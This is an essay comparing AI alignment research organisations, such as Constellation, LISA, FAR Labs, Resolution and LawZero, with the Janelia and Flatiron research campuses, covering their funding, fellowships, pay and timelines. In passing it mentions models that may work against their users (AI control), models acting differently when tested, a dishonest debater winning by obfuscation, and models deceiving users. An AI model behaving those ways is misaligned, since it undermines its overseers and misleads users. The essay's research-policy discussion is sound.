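Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does alignment research. A separate nonprofit, formed in 2023, now runs it. Constellation lists 33 staff, including Nicole Ross, the interim chief executive, and an executive chef. The staff organise events, manage research programmes, help people start organisations, keep the accounts and run the building. None is employed as a research engineer.

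Coefficient Giving has been the main funder, mostly under its former name, Open Philanthropy. It recommended $3 million for the office in June 2023, when people from roughly 20 organisations worked there (Open Philanthropy, *Constellation*, 2023). A year later it recommended $16.75 million for programmes and running costs (Good Ventures, *Constellation*, 2024).

In 2023 Constellation spent $2.8 million and earned $1.06 million from its services, according to Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a summary of its tax filing. The earnings presumably include what organisations paid for desks. Constellation's revenue rose to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*.

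Constellation now reports more than 300 visitors a week. Its job notice for a *Talent Mobilization Program Manager* gives a figure of over 200, from dozens of organisations across universities, companies, government and nonprofits. Neither number is comparable with Janelia's headcount, since both presumably include people who come in only for a weekly lunch.

Constellation runs several programmes that people can apply to. The Astra Fellowship is its largest commitment to newcomers. A visiting fellowship funds established safety researchers for three to six months, a three-month residency trains generalists, and an incubator gives new organisations office space and advice. Constellation also helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside these programmes, it offers access to "select individuals and teams", but it does not seem to publish its criteria or desk prices.

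### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023 near Old Street in central London. It is a charity with six trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. They include Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, which runs FAR Labs.

In early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff. Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact had their offices there, and at least six training and research programmes used the space. Individual members came from more than 50 other organisations and universities. LISA holds talks and other events, but outside organisations run most of the programmes it hosts.

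Under LISA's *Membership overview*, a visiting member normally works elsewhere and comes in occasionally. Organisations can reserve desks, rent private offices if there is room, and run their own programmes. Visiting members and organisations both have to apply.

Coefficient Giving has provided much of LISA's funding. In March 2025 it recommended £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) for general support, after earlier grants of £640,000 and £563,600, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). LISA advertised that year for a chief executive who could find more donors and develop other sources of income.

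### FAR Labs

FAR Labs belongs to FAR.AI, a nonprofit with more than 30 staff that does its own research. FAR Labs opened in March 2023 and soon had about 30 members. It had 40 by that December, according to FAR.AI's *News*, and has stayed at roughly that size.

Visitors can apply to work in FAR.AI's office free for up to four weeks. FAR.AI sets the price of longer memberships to cover running costs, according to its *Programs*. It first hoped membership fees would cover all costs, but the office was breaking even or losing a little money at the time. Coefficient Giving has also contributed $280,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*.

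The office is a small part of FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). FAR.AI also organises conferences and distributes $12 million of Coefficient Giving's money to outside researchers. Established experts must nominate these researchers, because FAR.AI lacks the staff to assess open applications.

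### The Astra Fellowship

Astra fellows spend five months in Berkeley working on a project with a mentor. They need no previous experience in AI safety. Fellows in one stream run machine learning experiments, and those in the other work on strategy and governance.

According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, each fellow gets $8,400 a month, and those doing experiments get about another $15,000 a month for computing. An experimental fellow therefore costs about $117,000 over five months, not counting desks, meals and staff. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the computing money would keep about eight GPUs running all month, compared with almost three per researcher at Flatiron.

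An Astra fellow's stipend is equivalent to $100,800 a year, slightly more than a Flatiron research fellow earns. But a Flatiron fellowship lasts at least two years, while the first phase of Astra's January 2026 round lasted 12 weeks, with an extension to the end of June. Astra fellows therefore have to start looking for their next job almost immediately.

Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, for employers such as Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which evaluates frontier models. Two fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, worked with Daniel Kokotajlo during Astra on the scenario that became *AI 2027* and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. Another fellow, Aryan Bhatt, now runs a team at Redwood and mentors new fellows.

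Constellation does not say how many people were in the cohort, or what happened to similar people outside it. Programmes like this can choose very strong applicants. Transformer reported that MATS, another training programme, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. So many of the people Astra picks would probably have found safety jobs anyway.

Suppose 16 of a cohort's 20 fellows, all doing experiments, got safety jobs, and so did 12 of 20 equally good applicants who just missed out. The fellowship would then have added four researchers to the field. Stipends and computing would have cost $2.34 million, or $146,000 for each of the 16 fellows who got safety jobs and $585,000 for each of the four added researchers. The true effect could be larger or smaller, and Constellation could estimate it by tracking the careers of applicants it narrowly rejects.

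Even a good comparison group would leave out the people the fellows displaced. If Redwood gave its only vacancy to a fellow, someone else did not get it. The placement rate also counts a job at an AI company the same whether the person does excellent research or very little.

### Hubs and campuses compared

| | Shared-office hubs | Janelia | Flatiron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Member organisations employ most researchers | HHMI employs them | The Simons Foundation employs them |
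| Research direction | Each organisation or fellow decides, often with a mentor | Group leaders decide within areas HHMI chooses | Center directors lead within fields the foundation chooses |
| Shared engineers | None advertised to members | Central engineers and project teams | Software engineers in the centers and the computing core |
| Computing | Members find their own; some Astra fellows get a budget | Central service | The institute's own clusters |
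| Length of support | Three to six months for most fellows | Up to ten years for an early-career group leader | Two years for a fellow; no fixed end for senior staff |
| Tools | Stay with whoever made them | Campus teams develop and distribute them | Staff maintain the main packages |
| Starting or stopping a field | Can attract people to a subject | HHMI can do both | The foundation can do both |

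Hubs have some influence over which subjects grow, but they cannot close one. In April 2026, FAR.AI and Redwood held a conference on AI control, which is about using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users. About 200 people came, and FAR.AI says frontier companies have begun to put the methods into practice. If LISA decided that a member organisation's research was pointless, it could take away the desks, but the organisation would keep its staff and grants, whereas a Janelia group leader whose area closes loses both staff and funding.

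The short programmes suit career changers better than people with an uncertain idea that is slow to develop. An alignment researcher at a hub might have several years of support, but that support would have to come from her employer's donors.

### Cheap and quick to open

A hub such as LISA costs far less than a campus, but it does not pay its members' salaries or computing bills. LISA's 2025 grant was less than 3% of the $60 million a year that the middle version of a 100-person alignment campus would cost. The office accounts for $3 million, or 5%, of that campus budget. A hub provides roughly that part plus some events, and organisations such as Apollo Research cover the rest from their own budgets. Donors who compare only the totals will therefore overestimate how much a hub saves.

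Hubs are faster to set up. FAR.AI opened its office eight months after it was founded, whereas Janelia took five years to open. A hub can also shrink by giving up a lease, and an organisation that is dissatisfied with a hub can move elsewhere without its researchers losing their jobs.

Hubs also spread risk in principle, because members raise their own money and can disagree with one another, but Coefficient Giving has funded all three hubs and many of the people who work in them. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in alignment, members could lose their grants just as their offices became more expensive. They could still seek other donors, unlike Janelia's group leaders.

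Members who have commented publicly are enthusiastic. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said conversations at Constellation were "an essential part" of how he formed his views on which safety research matters. Constellation's *Network & Research* features four papers, including one on how language models can pass on traits through hidden signals in data. It says some papers exist only because their authors met at Constellation, and others benefited from nearby colleagues' expertise. It does not identify which of the four are in the first group, so outsiders cannot apply Janelia's deletion test to them.

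In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight wrote that one round of MATS's London programme "would not have been possible without LISA". He also said that several participants found collaborators there and that one took a job with a member organisation. His account is useful because he knew the programme well, but he was not an independent judge, since he helped found LISA and was on its advisory board. Another member thanked LISA's staff for dealing with food and office equipment, a more modest benefit that is easier to believe.

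### Who gets a desk?

Two alignment researchers and several others familiar with the Bay Area criticised Redwood in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing would be "professionally unwise". At the time, Redwood ran Constellation, an office of about 30,000 square feet. The critics reported that about $7 million of the $21 million Redwood had received was for Constellation. Staff of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, also worked there, and some of Redwood's leaders had close personal ties to Open Philanthropy's grantmakers.

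Critics of Constellation worried that Open Philanthropy could not judge Redwood impartially. They also thought Redwood had less reason to publish, because its main funder could learn about its work in person. Some people told them that they felt pressure to defer to funders and senior researchers at lunch. The critics conceded that an office's atmosphere is hard to judge, and they had no survey to support the claim.

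Redwood saw a draft and sent corrections. Constellation's later separation from Redwood addresses part of the criticism, since a research organisation no longer decides which of its peers get a desk. But Constellation is still very close to its main funder, Coefficient Giving. Ross used to work there, and 13 of the 34 mentors listed for Astra's strategy and governance stream work there now. A fellow could learn a great deal from a grantmaker about which projects are worth doing, but she may also hesitate to tell him that his favourite project is a mistake, particularly if she hopes to apply for money next year.

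Constellation invites outsiders, which is good outreach but does little to help researchers find out where they are wrong. In November 2025 it held a workshop for people in industry, which consisted of talks and Q&A with safety researchers. It also arranges visits for senior decision-makers, meant to teach them about AI risks.

When LISA launched, a reader argued that legal and political researchers were vital to the field. LISA agreed and said it would judge each application by its membership criteria. Its rules also let it withdraw membership at its "complete discretion", even from one employee of a member organisation. Any shared office needs a way to remove a disruptive person, but this rule would also let LISA remove someone for an unpopular opinion. The researcher would keep her job, but losing her desk could make it harder to find her next job, because funders and researchers in this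 field share so few buildings.

### What would a hub need to add?

Suppose an Astra fellow writes a program that checks whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. It works on two models, and several organisations at Constellation want to use it, but then the fellowship ends and she takes a job at an AI company. At Janelia, a project team might take over a promising prototype, and at Flatiron a staff engineer might. At Constellation, a member organisation would have to spare someone to maintain it. That maintenance would begin immediately, because a new model could break the program within months.

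A hub that wanted to do this work would first need engineers with long contracts. Janelia's large project teams have about 12 people each. At the pay assumed for the middle version of the alignment campus, 12 engineers with ten GPUs each would cost about $7 million a year, more than half of Constellation's 2024 revenue. The hub would also need several years of guaranteed funding. LISA's £640,000 grant covered two years, which is too short to support long contracts.

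Someone would also have to choose the projects, since 12 engineers cannot serve dozens of organisations. The hub could charge members for most jobs and keep a central fund for tools that many would use, as Janelia's instrument engineers do. But whoever controlled that fund would set research priorities, which hubs have so far left to their members. An organisation whose request was rejected might suspect favouritism, especially if Coefficient Giving paid for the engineers and also funded the organisation whose request was accepted.

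Unlike Janelia, a shared office has to work with members from competing AI companies. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI mentor Astra fellows, but they may not be free to show unreleased models or internal code to engineers who also help a rival. Those engineers would probably have to use only public models and open-source tools, or negotiate a separate agreement with each company.

FAR.AI is the closest of the three to having such a team. Its researchers have released an open-source toolkit for measuring what a model could do without its safeguards, and in July 2026 they published a comparison of the safeguards on four frontier models. Both projects are part of FAR.AI's own research, while FAR Labs offers its members desks, meeting rooms, events and two meals a day. FAR.AI could try lending two or three engineers to FAR Labs members for a year, then check one year after the loan ends whether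 anyone still uses what they built.

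## Which features could an alignment campus copy?

Resolution is the nearest thing so far to an alignment campus. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, announced it in June 2026. Resolution employs its own scientists and engineers, unlike a shared-office hub, but its donor, Coefficient Giving, does not own it, so it is not an in-house campus like Janelia. The founders chose several of the same arrangements as Janelia and Flatiron, though they did not mention either one when they explained their plans.

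### Resolution's plan

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, previously held the same post at AISI and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured job in mathematics to join Timaeus. The founders first called the organisation Sequent, but Irving explained that they renamed it two weeks later because a friend's start-up already had that name.

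The founders want good reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can check it. In 2018 or 2019, when Irving and Dario Amodei were both at OpenAI, they were already arguing about how well good behaviour carries over. Some of Irving's distrust comes from later experience with Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. Sparrow mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

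Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, mostly in Berkeley, with some researchers in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A handful of research directors will report to Irving and have wide autonomy over what their divisions study, whom they hire and how they work. The first subjects include learning theory, the characters that models adopt, and scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones.

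The founders think one large organisation will do better than several small ones because research in one area can fill gaps in another. Scalable oversight is an example. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI by having people argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, then challenging the opponent to point it out. Irving said nobody has a good solution. Even if someone invents rules under which honesty wins, a learning theorist would still have to work out whether training leads a model to argue honestly.

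Separate organisations might exchange such ideas every six months, or six times in all if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in three years. Colleagues in one building could exchange them weekly, or about 150 times over the same period. The founders also argue that a large organisation can spread the cost of security and automation over many projects, and that donors will find it easier to fund.

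Coefficient Giving evidently agreed. According to Resolution, it confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025. It had about 15 staff and $30 million, enough for roughly 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*. A Gates Foundation grant later took the total above $35 million, LawZero reported. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more (LawZero, 2026). Some of that money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys,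 2026).

LawZero doesn't appear to have modeled itself on Janelia either. It is concentrating on one design, Scientist AI, which would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In July, its researchers presented a mathematical argument for the design's safety, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Resolution is spreading its money over several approaches because its founders don't know which will work.

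### Five years is too long

HHMI opened Janelia five years after deciding to build it. A donor who decided now and took as long would open an alignment campus in December 2031.

Many forecasters think AI will have overtaken human researchers by then. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive in two to three years. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, at least eight years after such a campus would open.

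A donor can save most of the five years by leasing an office, and more by starting with people who already work together, as Resolution did. The table shows how much this could matter, but its start-up times for leased offices are guesses.

| Way of starting | Time before research is going well | Useful years if AI overtakes researchers in 3 years | Useful years if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
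| New building, as at Janelia | 5 years | 0 | 5 |
| Leased office, new recruits | 18 months | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Leased office, existing teams | 6 months | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Hiring existing teams gives the campus two-thirds more useful time than recruiting new people if AI overtakes researchers in three years, but only about 12% more if that takes ten. With ten years, the donor might reasonably prefer to spend an extra year finding new people.

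An alignment campus that starts early may still wait years for results. Janelia needed four years to make its jGCaMP8 sensors, and the benefits of HHMI's long-term funding took about as long to appear among its Investigators. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led by cryptographers and an AI researcher, faces the same problem. Asked on its website whether its approach is fast enough, RESI answers, "It has to be". It also argues that definitions and impossibility proofs can be useful long before a complete solution. Alignment work has an advantage over biology because theorists can post a proof the day they finish it and don't have to wait for mice to grow.

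### Small groups

Janelia's limit of six people per lab kept lab leaders doing research themselves, and shared staff supplied the skills a small lab lacked. Working in small groups suits alignment research at least as well as it suits Janelia's research. A theorist may need only two or three colleagues, and someone running experiments can give much of the programming to AI agents.

But agents also make a limit on staff less effective. A leader with three staff and 40 agents may spend all day assigning tasks and reading reports, which is the kind of managing Janelia's founders wanted to prevent. A campus could instead require leaders to check the main steps of every result their group publishes. That would limit the group's output to what its leader can understand, however many agents it uses.

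Resolution has not adopted a size limit. If it divided 40 to 80 staff evenly among the six areas Irving listed, each area would have 7 to 13 people, including support staff. That is larger than a Janelia lab and much smaller than a Flatiron center.

### A single funder

Internal funding let Janelia's scientists choose slow problems because HHMI's endowment was far larger than the campus's budget. Resolution has one funder for now, but no endowment. If it employed 45 researchers and engineers at an average of $450,000 and 15 other staff at $200,000, with benefits at 25% of salary, its staff would cost $29 million a year. If computing, security and an office cost another $20 million a year, the base grant would last a little over two years and the full $160 million a little over three. That roughly matches Irving's forecast for superintelligence, but if superintelligence takes longer, Resolution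 will soon need to raise more money.

The conditional $52 million could also affect whom Resolution hires. Coefficient Giving has a good reason to hold back money that Resolution may not need, but a young organisation that gets more money for hiring well may be tempted to hire fast. Resolution was already "scaling to 60+ staff in six months", according to *Operations Staff*, a job notice on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. Janelia's leaders found that people rarely changed their working style after they arrived, so a bad year of hiring could be hard to undo.

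An alignment campus would do better with several funders who pay a few years in advance. Resolution plans to seek a mix of donors once it has results. LawZero already has government and philanthropic funders, so it could survive losing one. Governments bring their own demands, though. A Berlin office may help LawZero's research, but Germany would obviously want one anyway.

### Shared engineers

Janelia employs engineers centrally because a four-person lab cannot afford its own microscope designer. Flatiron does so partly because universities give nobody a reason to maintain software. AI agents weaken both reasons in alignment research, where most tools are software. An agent can often repair a library after a new version of Python breaks it, and it does not need first-author papers to advance a career.

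Resolution is still hiring engineers, but much of their job is to make agents useful. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* describes two tracks. Some engineers will build shared AI assistants and systems that run many experiments, much as Janelia's central staff build instruments for many labs. Others will join a research group and help turn its theories into experiments, which is closer to how Flatiron's centers employ programmers.

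Somebody also has to find the agents' mistakes. Suppose agents test 500 ideas for making a model more honest, and only five work. If 2% of the other 495 appear to work because of a bug or a badly chosen test, the researchers will see about ten false successes and five real ones. An independent check that catches 90% of the false successes would leave about one alongside the five real ones.

Resolution's founders hope to use theory and experiments to check each other in this way. Irving also thinks theory is easier to automate, because a computer can verify a proof. But a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one, and two checks help less if both rest on the same wrong assumption. The founders acknowledge that agents' mistakes will be hard to catch when the work depends on judgement, and they are not confident that automation will succeed in time.

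A campus should probably employ fewer people to write routine code and more to design tests and review results. This would save less money than a simple count of engineers suggests, since reviewers have to be very good and the AI agents that write the code cost money too. Mistakes can be harder to spot in alignment than in biology, where a researcher soon notices if a new sensor does not glow. If a faulty alignment test rates a model as honest, the researcher may not notice anything wrong.

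### Access to frontier models

Alignment researchers need frontier models both to study and to help with their research, and a donor cannot simply buy them the way HHMI bought microscopes.

Resolution's founders expect some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods. They think companies may refuse to share these models with an outside organisation that hasn't invested heavily in security. A company that wants to share one may also need someone else's permission.

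The cost of security is one of the better arguments for size. If protecting computers and data costs a small nonprofit $3 million a year, ten of them would pay $30 million, whereas one organisation with the same total staff might pay only a little more than $3 million. But that spending wouldn't guarantee access to a company's models. Before a donor pays for a secure site, the campus should have a written agreement with at least one company about which models it can use, how closely its researchers can examine them, and what they can publish.

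The campus can also choose problems that depend less on access. Irving described three ways to study superintelligence before it exists: experimenting on the most capable models available, designing small experiments that reproduce a problem expected later, and modeling such a problem mathematically. Companies mostly do the first. Outsiders can do the other two, and Resolution plans to do both. It has ruled out large training runs.

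OpenAI favours a similar division of labour. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argued that its own staff are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers should explore ideas that may not fit a company's plans. This division is sensible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because outsiders who only do theory will not find faults in its unreleased models.

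Even theorists would lose something without access to the companies' best agents. If the companies' own researchers have agents six months ahead of everyone else's, a campus that depends on automation will fall behind.

### Pay and limited terms

Janelia mainly competed with universities for its scientists, but an alignment campus has to compete with AI companies, which already have excellent equipment. OpenAI pays alignment researchers $295,000 to $500,000 plus shares, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*.

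Resolution offers engineers who work in person between $236,000 and $930,000, depending on seniority. Even the lowest salary is above Flatiron's advertised range for research scientists. Resolution says it won't match the shares that companies offer, which can be worth more than the salary. If average researcher pay were $450,000 instead of $300,000, the middle version of the 100-person alignment campus would cost about $73 million a year instead of $60 million.

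Independence can also attract people to a campus. Resolution's founders considered joining a company but thought "We might need to yell" if they found alignment was harder than companies hoped. They also feared that urgent work on current models would draw them away from theory. Some researchers will accept less money for these reasons, though most probably won't.

High demand for researchers also changes the purpose of limited terms. Janelia's terms make room for new people, and HHMI helps departing researchers because their next job is uncertain. An alignment researcher who leaves a campus can probably find another job quickly, so the campus will have more trouble keeping good people than getting them to move on. A ten-year term would also run past the dates in many AI forecasts. Contracts of two or three years, fully funded in advance, would be more believable.

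Janelia's small labs for young scientists would be more useful to copy. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders admit this could reduce opportunities for them. Alignment has far fewer places to learn than neuroscience, and the founders say experienced researchers are scarce.

Resolution could give a few young researchers two years to pursue their own ideas. Each would cost about $514,000 a year, which covers Resolution's lowest in-person engineering salary, benefits and ten rented GPUs. Ten of them would cost $5.1 million a year, about a tenth of Resolution's estimated budget. They would also take up senior researchers' time, which may be harder to give up than the money if the senior researchers think they have three years left.

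### A common site

Janelia brought physicists and biologists together at a shared site, which would be far easier to arrange for alignment researchers. An alignment campus can lease an office in Berkeley, where many of them already live, and doesn't need a riverside estate or apartments like Janelia's.

Resolution's remote staff will miss some of this benefit. A researcher in Melbourne can join a scheduled call but will not overhear a useful argument at lunch in California. The organisation seems to have accepted this so it can hire people who won't move, which is reasonable when good candidates are scarce.

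Security makes an open site harder to run. Janelia can show a visiting biologist its newest microscope, but a company that lends a campus an unreleased model will not want visitors to have access to it. The campus could keep secret models in a separate area and hold talks elsewhere. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with other organisations but says it does not know how this will fit with the security that companies require.

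Berkeley also has a disadvantage, since the field's researchers there already share funders, offices and friends. LawZero in Montréal and RESI in Massachusetts may add more variety to the field's ideas than another large group in California would. RESI plans to bring in economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and to keep in touch with AI companies through visitors.

### Scheduled changes of topic

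Janelia set up 15-year research areas because it expected each field to mature slowly and other labs to then take it over. Alignment changes too quickly for that timetable. A method can become standard at AI companies within a year, or a new kind of model can make it irrelevant.

A campus could instead ask each research director to name in advance which results would justify continuing or stopping. Other researchers could check progress every six months. If an area closed, its staff could often move to another one, since mathematicians have no laboratory animals to relocate. Resolution says its list of research areas is not fixed, but it does not appear to have published rules for closing one.

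Several approaches are safer than one. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If a campus pursues six approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

But Resolution's approaches all rely on automated research, so their chances of success are probably linked. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of working, each of the six approaches has a 20% chance of success if it does, and none succeeds otherwise. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶), or 37%. A portfolio like this needs at least one project that could succeed with ordinary human work.

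### The best case for a campus

A campus makes most sense for research that companies neglect and small nonprofits cannot do alone. Irving says companies do hardly any theory, and Resolution knew of no other large alignment organisation that concentrates on it. A campus could put learning theorists beside people working on oversight, give both groups good engineers, and pay for the security that a company might demand. Its researchers could also publish unfavourable findings about a model without asking permission from an employer that sells it.

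Resolution does worse on Janelia's deletion test than this suggests. Its founders were already doing much of this research at AISI and Timaeus, so donors are paying mainly for them to do it faster and together. The British government has also lost Irving, its chief AI safety scientist, and several of his colleagues. Irving, who left for family reasons, told 80,000 Hours that governments need more senior safety researchers and that AISI has trouble hiring them. A new campus can make a field seem to have grown more than it has, because some of the campus's researchers have only changed employers.

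Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said in an August 2026 debate with Irving that he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). Irving strongly disagreed. Even if Yudkowsky is right, Resolution could be worth its cost, provided its researchers can prove that important methods fail and persuade companies or governments to act on the proof.

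### The best case for grants

Grants can reach people who would never move to Berkeley. The Alignment Project, a fund that Irving's former team ran at AISI, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields including mathematics and economics, according to UK AISI. Researchers in so many places are less likely to share assumptions. A donor who dislikes a result can also easily stop funding that project without closing the others.

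The fund had £27 million, so its 60 projects would average £450,000 each if they used all of it. At that rate, Resolution's $160 million could pay for about 265 more projects. But only 41 shortlisted proposals went unfunded, and funding all of them would cost about $25 million. After that, the donor would have to support proposals that reviewers had rejected at the first stage, or wait for new ones. The case for grants therefore looks stronger for the next $25 million than for the whole $160 million.

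Donors can also fund new organisations with different goals. Coefficient Giving is using Project Tailwind to look for founders to work on important safety problems "that no one owns". This criterion is similar to Janelia's deletion test, but is applied before an organisation has hired staff or signed a lease.

### The best case for working inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies can study an unreleased model, change how it learns, and see whether the change works in a product that millions of people use. An outsider with a better method still has to persuade someone at the company to try it. If superintelligence is a year away, a researcher already at a company may have more influence than one who spends that year helping set up a campus.

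Irving thinks many company safety researchers should leave for governments or nonprofits, because companies already have so many that another adds less there. He is recruiting, so he has an interest in the answer. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives his view some support. It estimated that more than 500 people, mostly at companies, worked on improving models' behaviour through training and similar methods. But safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, which gives some support to the opposite view.

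Donors have little reason to pay the salaries of safety researchers at AI companies. The companies can pay these researchers themselves, and a gift might just replace money they would have spent anyway. Donors can still help people decide where to work.

### The best case for outside evaluators

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can examine a company's unreleased models and how the company uses them, and warn about a danger within months, if they have enough access to its systems. They do not need to train large models, and they do not work for the company whose product they are judging.

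Their work can also reach governments. Irving said AISI would combine its own research with METR's and Apollo's and present it to other governments, which paid more attention than they would have to the two nonprofits alone.

A good evaluation can show that a model deceives its users without showing how to train one that doesn't. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and may find it hard to criticise a company that could withdraw it. Funding evaluators suits a donor who expects the most dangerous decisions in the next year or two, because evaluators can start with the models companies have now. A campus better suits a donor who thinks current methods will fail and that researchers still have a few years to find new ones.
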